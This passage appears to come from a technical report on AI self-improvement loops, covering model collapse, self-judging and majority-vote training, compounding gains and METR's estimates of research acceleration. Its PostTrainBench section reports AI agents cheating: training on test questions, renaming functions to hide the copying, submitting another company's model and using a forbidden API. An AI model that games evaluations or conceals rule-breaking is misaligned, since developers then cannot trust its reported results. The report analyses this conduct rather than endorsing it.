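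AlphaZero's training took little time but a lot of compute, with 5,000 of Google's specialized chips generating games and another 64 training the networks. Its 700,000 updates are far more than the few thousand in the RL runs on language models described earlier. AlphaZero shows that a loop can keep improving a system well beyond a few rounds, but not that it can do so with little compute.

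## Repeated fine-tuning on a model's own unchecked answers

AlphaZero's training used the rules of the game to grade every result. Many tasks have no such verifier. No program can determine whether an essay is good, and an expert may need weeks to check a new mathematical result. If repeated fine-tuning worked without a verifier, a developer could improve a model on these tasks with computing power alone.

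### Training on everything the model writes

The simplest form of repeated fine-tuning trains each new model on everything the previous one wrote. This can lead to model collapse, in which quality and variety fall from one generation to the next.

Random sampling alone can narrow the range of subjects a model writes about. Suppose that 1% of the texts in a collection are about beekeeping, and that a model learns this share perfectly. It then writes 100 texts for training the next model. The chance that none of them is about beekeeping is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If that happens, the next model is trained on no texts about beekeeping, so neither it nor any later model writes about the subject. If two of the 100 texts are about beekeeping, its share doubles to 2% for the next round. The shares keep drifting like this until all the texts are about one subject. The chance that this subject is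 beekeeping is 1%, its original share.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, show that this outcome is certain in the long run if each generation is trained on only a limited sample of the previous generation's output, though larger samples delay it. In a real language model, a lost subject can still appear, but is extremely unlikely to. But a real model also fits its training text imperfectly, and those errors pass to the next generation.

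The experiment used OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. Fine-tuning it on real Wikipedia text lowered its perplexity on such text from 115 to 34. Each later generation was trained on text written by the previous one. Without any of the original text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text, the increase was minor. The models wrote with beam search, which looks for high-probability continuations, so beam search probably caused some of the loss of rare text.

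Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, object that developers don't normally throw away their old data. They pretrained a series of small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on a collection of simple children's stories. The loss on real test stories rose when each generation's stories replaced the previous collection, but stayed the same or fell when they were added to it. Models still got worse, though more slowly, when the collection grew just as fast but contained only the latest model's stories, so the larger collection doesn't fully explain the benefit of keeping old data.

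For a simple linear model, they could work out how the error builds up. If new data replace the old, every generation adds as much error as the first, so the total after ten generations is 10 times the first generation's error. If the data accumulate, generation i supplies only 1/i of the collection, and its contribution to the squared error is 1/i². The total after ten generations is then at most

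1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/100 ≈ 1.55

and it never exceeds 1.65, however long the loop runs. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the protection doesn't depend on human authorship. It comes from keeping data that the loop did not produce.

A model can avoid collapse without improving. *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training* (Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) looked for improvement in much larger models, the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of the open model OLMo-2. In each of three rounds, the current model wrote a billion tokens and then continued pretraining on them. The table shows the results when the model wrote these tokens without a prompt. Each score is an average over six tests of knowledge and reasoning.

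| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, average score | 59.9 | 59.5 | 58.9 | 58.6 |
| 7B, perplexity | 11.04 | 11.34 | 11.65 | 11.84 |
| 13B, average score | 65.3 | 64.5 | 64.2 | 63.6 |
| 13B, perplexity | 9.61 | 9.32 | 9.96 | 10.24 |

The average score never rose above its starting value, even when the model continued short passages of real text or the researchers filtered its output by perplexity. The one apparent improvement, in the larger model's perplexity after the first round, is doubtful because a separate comparison in the same study shows that model's perplexity rising slightly. A billion tokens of real text raised the smaller model's score to 60.6 and lowered both models' perplexity, so the training settings were not at fault. The damage from self-written text was small, at one or two points over three rounds.

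A loop might also strengthen a model's habits. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) tested this with seven traits, including flattery, superstitious optimism and a mystical tone the paper calls bliss. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect.) Roe and colleagues gave a model a trait by fine-tuning it on a few examples, had it answer new prompts, and trained the next model on the answers. Each new model started from the same initial weights. A separate model scored the trait from 1 to 100. Roe and colleagues counted the trait as amplified if its score in the fourth cycle or later was at least 15 points above the first trained model's.

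With SFT, traits mostly stayed level or faded. The optimistic trait grew when the first model trained on 24 examples and each later one on 30 or 40, but when the first model trained on 26, the trait had almost vanished by the sixth cycle. Ten reruns of one successful run with different random seeds all failed to reproduce its result. In a version that used free-form documents instead of answers, traits grew in only 12 of 270 trials. Growth usually made the text less coherent, and one model ended up writing little except lucky emojis.

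Results differed with direct preference optimization, where each cycle trained the model to prefer its predecessor's answers to the initial model's. When training continued from the predecessor's weights, traits grew under a wide range of settings, and the text often stayed fairly coherent. Most of the growth disappeared when every cycle restarted from the initial weights.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a model shows a trait in 10% of its answers, or odds of 1 to 9, and each cycle of preference training doubles the odds. If every cycle restarts from the original model, the odds reach 2 to 9, or 18%, and stay there. If each cycle continues from the previous one, they reach 16 to 9, or 64%, after four cycles. SFT doesn't raise the odds this way because it only copies the previous model's answers, usually with some loss.

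The experiments used small datasets and assumed that users always prefer the newest model's answers. But the continuing version resembles how a company repeatedly updates a product based on user ratings, and users may well reward flattery. Roe and colleagues suggest limiting how many preference-training cycles build on one another.

### The model as its own judge

To improve, a loop has to prefer better answers to worse ones. Without a verifier, that requires the model to be better at judging answers than at producing them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define the generation-verification gap as

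gap = accuracy of the answers the judge accepts − accuracy of all answers

Suppose a model writes 100 answers and 40 are right. It then judges its own answers and accepts 32 of the right ones and 24 of the wrong ones. The accepted answers are 57% right, compared with 40% for all the answers, so the gap is 17 points. A fine-tuned model that copied the accepted answers perfectly would improve by that much. If the model accepted right and wrong answers at the same rate, the gap would be zero, however confident its judgments were.

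Song and colleagues measured this gap in base models from several families, using 128 answers per question. On mathematics, the smallest models had almost no positive gap, even though they solved some of the problems. With some judging methods, the gap as a share of the possible improvement grew steadily with pretraining compute. When one model judged another's answers, the gap widened with a stronger judge and narrowed with a stronger answering model, presumably because a stronger model's mistakes are harder to spot.

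The gap also depends on the task. On trivia questions it was below one point for every model, since a model that doesn't know an answer is no better at recognizing it than at producing it. Small sudoku puzzles should suit self-judging much better, because checking a grid is easier than filling one in. Alibaba's Qwen2-72B got 8.8% of its sudoku answers right, and filtering them by its own judgment raised this to 25.8%. Smaller versions of the model gained nothing, so a task that is easy to check in principle can still be too hard for a particular model to check.

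On school mathematics problems, repeating the process reduced the gap almost to zero within two or three rounds in models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, at about the same rate for each size. As in the checked loops, the filter has less to remove after each round. Pass@k fell for large k, which suggests that the models were losing rare correct answers. Part of the first round's improvement came only from learning the answer format.

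The best-known loop of this kind comes from *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024). It started with Llama 2 70B, fine-tuned on 3,200 human-written examples of following instructions and 1,630 examples of judging answers. For each new prompt, the model wrote four answers and scored each out of five. Preference training then taught the model to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest-scoring one. After two rounds, GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to GPT-4 Turbo's 20.4% of the time, up from 9.9%. The model also became a better judge without any new examples of judging. Its agreement with human rankings rose from 78.7% to 81.7% of comparisons.

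The loop might sustain itself if better judging leads to better answers and those lead to better judging, but two rounds provide only weak evidence of this. The answers became 2.3 times as long, and judges tend to favor long answers, although a small blind comparison by the researchers agreed with GPT-4's verdicts. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 60.3% to 57.7%, so the model mostly improved at presenting its existing knowledge. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) also reports that earlier methods of this type do poorly in mathematics, and has the model judge each step of a solution instead.

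The process also relied on other models. A separate, fixed model wrote the new prompts, and Anthropic's Claude 2 helped decide when to stop training. How well the model judged answers also depended heavily on its instructions. Before any training as a judge, it agreed with human rankings 65.1% of the time under the researchers' own scoring instructions, but only 26.6% under an earlier set.

### Majority vote as the reward

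A model can also grade itself without reading its answers. In RL with majority vote, the model attempts each problem many times, and the training program rewards every attempt that reaches the most common answer. Suppose the model is right 40% of the time and no single wrong answer comes up more than 10% of the time. The vote will almost always pick the right answer, so it is a good substitute for an answer key. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) predicts that the method will keep working as long as the vote is more accurate than a single attempt.

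The same update does harm when the most common answer is wrong. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) applies the usual formula for RL with a penalty of strength β, q(y) ∝ p(y) × e^(R/β), but with a reward R of 1 for the most common answer and 0 for any other. With β = 1, a wrong answer that starts at 45% probability rises to 69%, 86% and 94% in three rounds, while a right answer that starts at 30% falls to about 3%. On any one problem, then, voting tends to make the model's initial most common answer permanent.

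In one set of experiments, a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters was trained on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, training with the model's majority-vote answers matched or beat training with the true answers on three tests. Later, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. With the most stable settings the researchers found, accuracy collapsed after about 1,000 updates, or four passes through the problems.

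This kind of training can reduce a model's accuracy to almost zero. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) describes a run in which a model of the same size drifted toward answering "1" to every question. Its attempts then agreed almost perfectly, so the reward approached its maximum, while accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, about the share of problems whose answer is 1. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another small model trained on hard competition problems, where almost all its majority answers were wrong from the start. Agreement climbed toward 100% and accuracy fell to zero. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that majority answers are much more often wrong on harder problems, which are the ones where developers most need a substitute for an answer key.

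The early gains are harder to explain than the collapse. After training, some models do better on a single attempt than their own vote did before training, which would be impossible if voting only strengthened each problem's most common answer. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains this by the combined effect of the whole batch. Each update combines hundreds of problems, and a problem's own term accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. In one batch, the vote was wrong on 76 problems, but the combined update still made right answers more likely on 82% of them.

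Wrong votes do little harm if their errors are unrelated. Suppose a program flips each right-or-wrong grade at random with probability ε. After it subtracts the group average, the expected update is

(1 − 2ε) × the update from the true grades

With 30% of the grades flipped at random, the update is 40% as large but points in the same direction. Random errors mostly cancel across a large batch because their sum grows only with the square root of the batch size, while the signal the problems share grows in proportion to it. Errors that follow a common rule don't cancel. When Wilson and colleagues flipped about 20% of the grades by a rule based on answer length, the resulting update had little in common with the true one.

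This also helps explain the later collapse. Unrelated mistakes on different problems can cancel out, but a habit of answering "1" shifts the answers to every problem the same way. Wilson and colleagues trained for only about 20 updates, before any such collapse. In that time, a 4-billion-parameter model's majority answer changed from wrong to correct on 13 of 66 hard problems that it had not trained on. On a mathematics test, training on votes raised majority-vote accuracy from 74.7% to 77.2%, while training with true answers raised it to 84.5%. Results from Qwen models may also overstate the method's benefit, because those models can improve even when the reward is unrelated to correctness.

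Researchers have proposed many safeguards, such as intervening when a correct answer starts to disappear from the votes. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), these safeguards reduce the problem, but the reward still depends on the model's own answers.

### Models that write their own problems

A fixed set of problems eventually becomes too easy, so some loops have the model write new ones. *Absolute Zero* (2025) does this for programming, starting from a Qwen base model. The model proposes tasks, and a Python interpreter runs the code to establish the right answer. Because the interpreter is an outside verifier, this is a checked loop, even though people supply no problems or other data.

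As He and colleagues describe it, R-Zero has no such check. One model writes problems, another solves them, and the solver's majority answer is treated as correct. The problem-writing model earns the highest reward when the solver's confidence is near 50%. This target seems sensible because grades are most informative there, but an impossible or ambiguous problem can split the vote as evenly as a difficult one.

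*Questioning the Questions* (2026) used GPT-5.6 Sol to judge whether problems from five R-Zero rounds were valid, sampling 200 from each round. The valid share fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. To find problems of the right difficulty, R-Zero discards those on which the solver's attempts agree too much or too little. Among the fifth-round problems it kept, only 27.6% were valid, a lower share than in the full sample for that round.

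Other papers report better results from loops of this type. *The Self-Improvement Paradox* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents Crescent, in which a model writes mathematics questions, removes near-duplicates and answers the rest by majority vote. Fine-tuning on these questions and answers improved the model's mathematical reasoning and preserved its general performance. In *MM-Zero* (2026), a loop for models that also process images, the 8-billion-parameter model was still improving in the fifth round. Its average score on visual mathematics rose from 50.7% to 54.1% after three rounds, and to 56.6% after five. So performance need not decline within five rounds, but five rounds are too few to show that the gains would last.

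### Whether a closed loop can add information

There is a general argument that none of these loops can go far, because a model can't learn anything from itself that it didn't already contain. Information theory has a precise version of it. Let W stand for the facts about the world, D for the data the model trained on, and Y for everything the model later writes. If the model has no other contact with the world, then

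I(W; Y) ≤ I(W; D)

where I measures how many bits one thing reveals about another. However much the model writes, the text can't reveal more about the world than its training data did.

The theorem is correct, but it doesn't account for the work needed to use information. The rules of sudoku and a half-filled grid determine the solution, so in this sense the finished grid contains no new information, but finding it can still be hard. Or suppose a model can multiply two four-digit numbers step by step but can't give the product at once. It could work through 100,000 such problems and then train on the products without the steps. If it learned to answer immediately, it would have gained a useful skill without receiving any new information. AlphaZero did something similar on a far larger scale, since the rules of chess already imply which moves are good.

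The inequality limits facts much more tightly. A model that has never read who won last week's election can't find out by thinking about it, and the near-zero gap on trivia questions fits this. The limit is looser for facts that follow from others the model has read. Yang's synthetic texts helped with these facts, up to the ceiling set by the original documents.

For skills, the practical limit is how well the loop separates good work from bad. Even a little outside help can matter a lot. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that successful self-improvement owes much to the people who design the prompts and filters, and the effect of the scoring instructions on the self-rewarding model supports this. True answers to a few problems may also help. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), wrong majority answers were the main cause of collapse. The paper's method selects the problems on which the true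 answer would change the update most, and obtains the true answers to those. Training on these problems alone, without the model's own votes, still brought strong gains.

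## Whether the gains compound from one model to the next

The loops in the last two sections repeat a single procedure, usually with the same base model and the same kind of problem. Each new model a company releases also benefits from new data, more computing power and whatever help its developers get from the previous model. The gains compound if one model's improvement makes the next improvement larger.

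### A simple model of compounding

Suppose that the first run adds g points to a score, and that every later run adds a fixed fraction r of what the run before it added. For r below 1, the total gain approaches

g + gr + gr² + … = g ÷ (1 − r)

Here r is the ratio of each run's gain to the previous run's. If the first run adds 10 points, the total gain approaches 20 points when r is 0.5 and 100 when r is 0.9. When r is 1, every run adds another 10 points, so the total grows steadily without limit. When r is above 1, each run adds more than the last. At r = 1.1, the tenth run adds almost 24 points.

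The table gives rough values of r for the loops of training on checked answers, calculated from the pass@1 scores that Costello et al. and Liu et al. reported.

| Model and test | Gain in each round (points) | Each gain as a fraction of the last |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B, GSM8K | 10.6, 3.5, 0.9, 0.7 | 0.33, 0.26, 0.78 |
| Gemma2-9B, GSM8K | 14.7, 1.2, 0.1 | 0.08, 0.08 |
| Gemma2-9B, CodeContests | 2.2, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.14, 1.00 |
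| Llama 3.2 3B, DeepMind Mathematics | 9.0, 5.0, 3.4 | 0.56, 0.68 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 1.2, 1.1, 0.9 | 0.92, 0.82 |

Many of the later ratios mean little, because a gain of a few tenths of a point could be chance. But a constant r of 1/3 fits the longest series well. It predicts a total gain of 15.9 points for Gemma2-2B, and the measured total was 15.7. Most of these loops had an r between 0.1 and 0.7. Qwen3-8B's was closer to 1, but it gained only about a point per round. The table leaves out two models that ended below their starting scores. The nearest thing to an exception is MM-Zero, which gained slightly more per round in its last two rounds (1.25 points) than in its first three (1.13). The 100% limit on scores must eventually push r down, but Gemma2-9B stalled well below it, at 82%.

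The value of r also depends on the scale, so anyone who claims that progress compounds has to specify what they are measuring. If the longest task a model can complete goes from one hour to two, four and then eight, the gains are 1, 2 and 4 hours, and r is 2. The gains are equal when counted in doublings, so r is 1 on that scale.

Successive releases also get help from outside the loop, such as new problems, more GPUs and the work of researchers. If this help adds h points each time, then

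gain from this release = h + r × gain from the last release

If each release gains h points from outside help plus r times the previous release's gain, the gains settle at h ÷ (1 − r) when r is below 1. With h = 3 and r = 0.4, each release eventually adds 5 points, two-thirds more than it would without feedback, but progress doesn't keep accelerating. The two updates to Claude Fable 5 added 4.7 and 4.8 points to its AECI. These gains fit much weaker feedback with steady outside help just as well as they fit r = 1. Finding r would require knowing how much of each gain came from the previous model.

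### Better data and better grades

Fine-tuning feeds back most directly when a fine-tuned model generates training data for its successor. Microsoft AI did this within one project, using supervised fine-tuning on about a million good rollouts to replace a damaged model with a fresh one. Muennighoff and colleagues got a better student from the same 1,000 questions when a stronger teacher generated the solutions.

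This kind of data mostly preserves an earlier gain at low cost. The next RL run adds much to that gain only if the developer also has harder problems that the model sometimes solves.

A better model can also be a better grader, which matters most where no program can check the answer. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on DeepSeek's newest models, describes replacing the separate grader usually used in preference tuning with the model being trained. The model grades answers using a written rubric, and RL improves both its grading and its answering. DeepSeek reports that this makes the scores robust and requires only a small, varied set of human annotations.

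It is less clear whether a shared grader can sustain the gains. Song and colleagues found that a stronger judge is better at filtering a given model's answers, but that a stronger model's mistakes are harder to filter. If judging and answering improve together, the two effects may roughly cancel.

### Merging specialists

RL runs on different subjects can interfere with one another, so DeepSeek trained its V4 specialists separately. For each field, such as mathematics, programming, agent tasks or following instructions, it took the base model, applied SFT on examples from that field, then ran RL with GRPO. It also trained separate models for short, long and very long reasoning, using different length penalties. It then used more than ten of these models as teachers and merged them into one model. The merge replaced the RL run on mixed tasks that DeepSeek had used for V3.2.

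The method is on-policy distillation, but with several teachers. Training lowers

L = Σ w_i KL(p ‖ q_i)

where p is the merged model's distribution over next tokens, q_i is that of specialist i, and w_i is the weight on that specialist. KL(p ‖ q_i) is large when the merged model favors tokens that the specialist would rarely write. According to DeepSeek, the merged model learns from the specialist relevant to the task at hand, so the mathematics specialist guides it on mathematics problems.

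Suppose that only two tokens are possible at some point in a solution. The merged model gives them 60% and 40%, and the specialist gives them 90% and 10%. Then

KL = 0.6 × ln(0.6 ÷ 0.9) + 0.4 × ln(0.4 ÷ 0.1) ≈ 0.31

A method that needs less compute uses only the token that the merged model wrote. Its estimate is −0.41 in 60% of cases and +1.39 in the rest, which averages to the same 0.31 but is much noisier. DeepSeek says this noise often makes training unstable, so it compares the probabilities of every token in the vocabulary.

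Other developers also merge specialist models. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists MiMo-V2-Flash, Nemotron-Cascade 2 and KAT-Coder-V2 as examples. MiMo's method can combine the teachers' token-by-token corrections with rewards for right answers, so the merged model could in principle outperform its teachers.

Merging alone combines skills without compounding them. Even a perfect merger would only match the best specialist in each field, for the same reason that a distilled student tends to stay below its teacher. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) describes a partial exception among models that process images. The merged model did better than the specialist for embodied tasks (those involving action in a physical setting) because other specialists were stronger on some of those tasks. When the researchers repeated the experiment with more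 narrowly trained specialists, the gain on embodied tasks came only from the embodied specialist.

The main advantage of training specialists separately and then merging them is probably time. Ten teams can run RL at the same time, and a problem in one field doesn't delay the others. DeepSeek says that its software for merging many teachers speeds up its releases considerably. But its specialists started from the base model, not from the previous release, so the gains don't carry over automatically to a new base model. Merging also doesn't account for all of V4's improvement. Before any post-training, the V4-Pro base model scored 55.2% on a test of simple facts, compared with 28.3% for the V3.2 base model.

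### Models that fine-tune other models

A third possible feedback is for AI systems to do the engineering work of fine-tuning themselves. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents ten hours on one H100 GPU to make a small base model score as high as possible on one test. An agent here is a language model inside a program that lets it edit files, run commands and search the web. They used four base models, with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, and seven tests covering mathematics, science, programming, function calling (writing exact commands for other software), creative writing and health advice.

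The agents had to find their own data and write their own training code. The rules barred them from training on test questions or submitting a different model, and a judge model checked for violations. A run that broke the rules received the untrained base model's score. The overall score is a weighted average that gives more weight to tests where the developers' own tuning had brought smaller gains.

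| Models tested | Average score |
|---|---|
| Base models, without examples | 7.5% |
| Base models, with a few examples in the prompt | 18.1% |
| Tuned by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.9% |
| Tuned by Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.1% |
| Tuned by Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2% |
| Tuned by their developers | 51.1% |

The agents improved quickly, from 9.9% to 23.2% in about six months. But the models tuned by the best agent, Opus 4.6, scored only 5.1 points higher than base models given a few examples in the prompt, and function calling accounts for all of that lead. The tuned models scored 75.9% on function calling, compared with 1.7% for the prompted base models, which added about 5.5 points to their average. On the other six tests taken together, the tuned models did slightly worse than the prompted ones. Rank and colleagues expect that an agent could reach the 30% range just by teaching base models to follow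 instructions and format their answers.

In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to train Gemma-3-4B for the programming test HumanEval. It found a public dataset, wrote a filter to remove test questions, and started training on 203,178 examples. Training was only 38% done after almost six hours and timed out. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, fixed a missing file that stopped the model from loading, and used the remaining time to train again. The score rose from zero to 37.3%, and the agent's own model usage cost $4.62.

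In three cases, an agent's tuned model outscored the developer's own tuned version. On function calling, an agent raised Gemma-3-4B to 89%, while Google's version scored 67%. But the agent was tuning for a single test, while Google needed a model that was good at many things. Every agent relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Only the Claude agents used reinforcement learning (RL), always after SFT, and Opus 4.6 used it in 3% of its tasks.

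The judge raised 23 flags for using test material across five agents. Opus 4.6, the best agent, received 12 of them in 84 runs. It copied test questions into its training scripts, and in one case renamed functions, which hid the copying. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 questions of a science test and repeated them ten times. Kimi K2.5 gave up on its own training and submitted Alibaba's finished model. GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted early in one run that it was not allowed to use OpenAI's paid API to generate data, then did so about four and a half hours later, probably because the rule was no longer in its context.

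Cheating of this kind is a practical problem for a company that wants its models to improve their successors. If an agent raises its score by training on the test data, the next round builds on an improvement that doesn't exist.

Several later systems have raised scores on PostTrainBench, according to *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026). DataMaster organizes the agent's attempts at preparing data into a tree and records what worked. AutoTrainess turns planning, training and evaluation into explicit steps, and ANDES uses diagnostic reports to decide what synthetic data to write next. These systems improve the software around the model, which can affect scores a great deal. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% in OpenAI's own agent program and 7.7% in another.

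RSI-Dojo generates many fine-tuning tasks that an agent can run, and records the agents' attempts as training data. If a model trained on those attempts becomes better at fine-tuning, it can help make a successor that is better still, which is the kind of feedback r is meant to capture.

In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, Nathan Lambert doubts that PostTrainBench scores will reveal much about a self-improvement loop. He estimates that more than 90% of the difficulty of post-training is in gaining the last 1 to 3% of performance, especially without damaging other abilities. PostTrainBench tests one ability at a time, so an agent's score doesn't drop if it damages the model's other abilities.

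### The faster trend since 2024

Strong feedback should speed up progress as models improve, and progress has sped up. Epoch AI estimates that the highest ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterward. It also finds that METR's time horizons began to grow 40% faster in October 2024.

In a separate analysis from April 2026, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier models' results and checked how well each predicted later ones. On the ECI, the time horizon and an index of mathematics tests, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others. Reasoning models began at a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast. The time horizon is on a logarithmic scale, so a straight line means steady doubling. Some curves that keep getting steeper predicted nearly as well, so the data can't rule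 out continuing acceleration.

A fourth measure, which uses the machine-learning test WeirdML, showed no speed-up, as a single straight line fitted best. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent RL has not focused on such conditions. The WeirdML data also covered only about a year before reasoning models, so a real change might not show.

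Progress sped up in 2024 in programming and mathematics, where programs can check the answers, which suggests that RL was the cause. AI help with research is a poor explanation for that period, because even Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, could barely improve a base model on PostTrainBench.

Researchers who attribute the break in the trend to RL disagree about what should happen next. If Anthropic began large-scale RL about a year after OpenAI, as nostalgebraist suggests, each company's progress speeds up only once but continues at the faster rate.

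Vladimir Nesov suggested in 2025 that the acceleration might be temporary. RL compute could grow very fast while it was small compared with pretraining, but after catching up it could grow only as fast as a company's total compute. If every tenfold increase in RL compute adds the same number of points, slowing from tenfold to threefold growth a year would cut the yearly gain from RL by about half, because a threefold increase is 0.48 of a tenfold one on a logarithmic scale. Nesov calculated that if the acceleration ended soon, RL would have moved the long-term trend forward by less than a year.

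The slowdown has not appeared so far. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The earlier version put it at about four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The two versions use different tasks, so the small difference may not be real. Nesov's mechanism could still be at work, because few companies have said how close their RL compute is to their pretraining compute, and faster progress in pretraining since early 2026 may have hidden a slowdown in the gains from RL.

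### Evidence that AI is speeding up research

The strongest evidence for feedback between models comes from Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on eleven weeks that METR staff spent at the company from August to October 2026, holding about fifteen interviews and examining internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the main estimate, which is that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3.

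The public part of the case depends on the AECI. Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but is very unsure. If the pace doubled and AI supplied 80% of the added speed, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help.

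Anthropic's unreleased models strengthen the case that progress has sped up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos with no change in the rate of progress. The unreleased models make that explanation much harder to maintain. Adding the latest of them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

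But the AECI can only show that progress sped up, and the timing also fits nostalgebraist's explanation. METR's comparison begins in October 2025, around when Anthropic may have started to get the full benefit of large-scale RL. When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others. A late start on RL would also produce this gap, because OpenAI's faster progress would already be in the earlier period. METR thinks causes other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025.

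The public ECI gives a rough check. Epoch AI puts o1-mini, from September 2024, at 136.6, GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150, and Claude Fable 5.2, from November 2026, at 174. The highest scores rose at about 15 points a year over the first eleven months and 19 over the next fifteen, or 1.3 times as fast. Even this speed-up is uncertain, because if o1-mini's true score is at the low end of its 90% interval, 133.0, the earlier rate was 18.5 points a year, almost the same as the later one.

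An average over many tests may also miss the abilities that matter most for AI research. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra took the lead on the ECI with 166 but scored 164 on software engineering alone, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167.

More direct evidence comes from how Anthropic's researchers work. In July 2026, METR (2026) estimated what an eightfold increase in code would mean for a researcher's total output. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, one standard economic formula gives

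8^0.5 ≈ 2.83

so output would nearly triple. The estimate assumes that each line of code is worth as much as before, and the share of time is important too. If coding took 30% of the time, the formula would give only 1.87. Research output is also not the same as progress in capabilities, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas, however quickly they write the code.

METR had better evidence than this, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Outsiders therefore can't check the 80% figure. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its staff and Anthropic's researchers remain uncertain about it. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed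 the company's early warning threshold in July.

If progress runs at double speed for one year, that could be a one-time shift to a faster pace or the start of continuing acceleration. If AI help is the main cause and grows with the models' abilities, progress should speed up again, including at companies that have been running large-scale RL for years.

### Retraining as a brake on feedback

Even if AI systems did all AI research, a company might still have to wait months for each new model to train. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch* (2025) assumes that AI has already taken over this research and examines whether the wait would prevent a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software at an accelerating pace.

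Forethought measures feedback by how many times software efficiency must double before the pace of progress doubles. It roughly estimates five doublings, with a range from two to more than ten. Doubling the overall pace also requires halving training time, which developers can do by using one more doubling in efficiency to train an equally capable model on half the compute. Accounting for retraining therefore raises the estimate from five to six.

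We can see how little that changes by repeating the sum from the start of this section with months instead of points. If the pace doubles after every five doublings, each doubling takes 87% as long as the one before, and an endless series of them takes 7.7 times as long as the first. If the pace doubles after every six, each takes 89% as long as the one before, and the series takes 9.2 times as long as the first. The second series is about 20% longer, which matches Forethought's figure. Retraining matters more when feedback is very strong. If the pace would otherwise double after every doubling, the delay is about 70%.

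Forethought also built a more detailed model, which gave larger delays. The table shows how many months pass before capabilities become infinite in the model, though real capabilities would reach some limit first.

| Software doublings before the pace doubles | No retraining | Retraining, first run takes 30 days | Retraining, first run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
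| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

The delays are larger because this model starts with progress ten times faster than in 2025 but training runs as long as before. In the simpler calculation, developers shorten their runs along the way. Forethought calls the whole analysis a rough research note and concludes that retraining would slow the feedback but not stop it.

Fine-tuning matters here because it can improve a model without pretraining a new one. Forethought's version without retraining covers improvements that take effect immediately, such as better prompts and tools, and "perhaps also fine-tuning". A short SFT run fits that description, but an RL run that takes weeks or uses as much compute as pretraining fits it less well, because the developer has to wait for that run too.

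### Lossy self-improvement

Lambert accepts that AI models are becoming central to AI development, but expects progress to be closer to linear than exponential. Interconnects defines recursive self-improvement as a loop in which models keep producing better models, each improvement leads to a larger one, and the process doesn't lose efficiency. Lambert calls the likely outcome "lossy self-improvement" because friction weakens all three conditions.

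One thing that slows compounding is that AI can automate only narrow parts of research. Agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's loss, while the best researchers make many ideas work together and judge which improvements users will notice. METR's November tests are consistent with this. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

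Adding more agents also brings diminishing returns. Lambert cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If a share f of the work can be spread over n workers and the rest can't, the speed-up is

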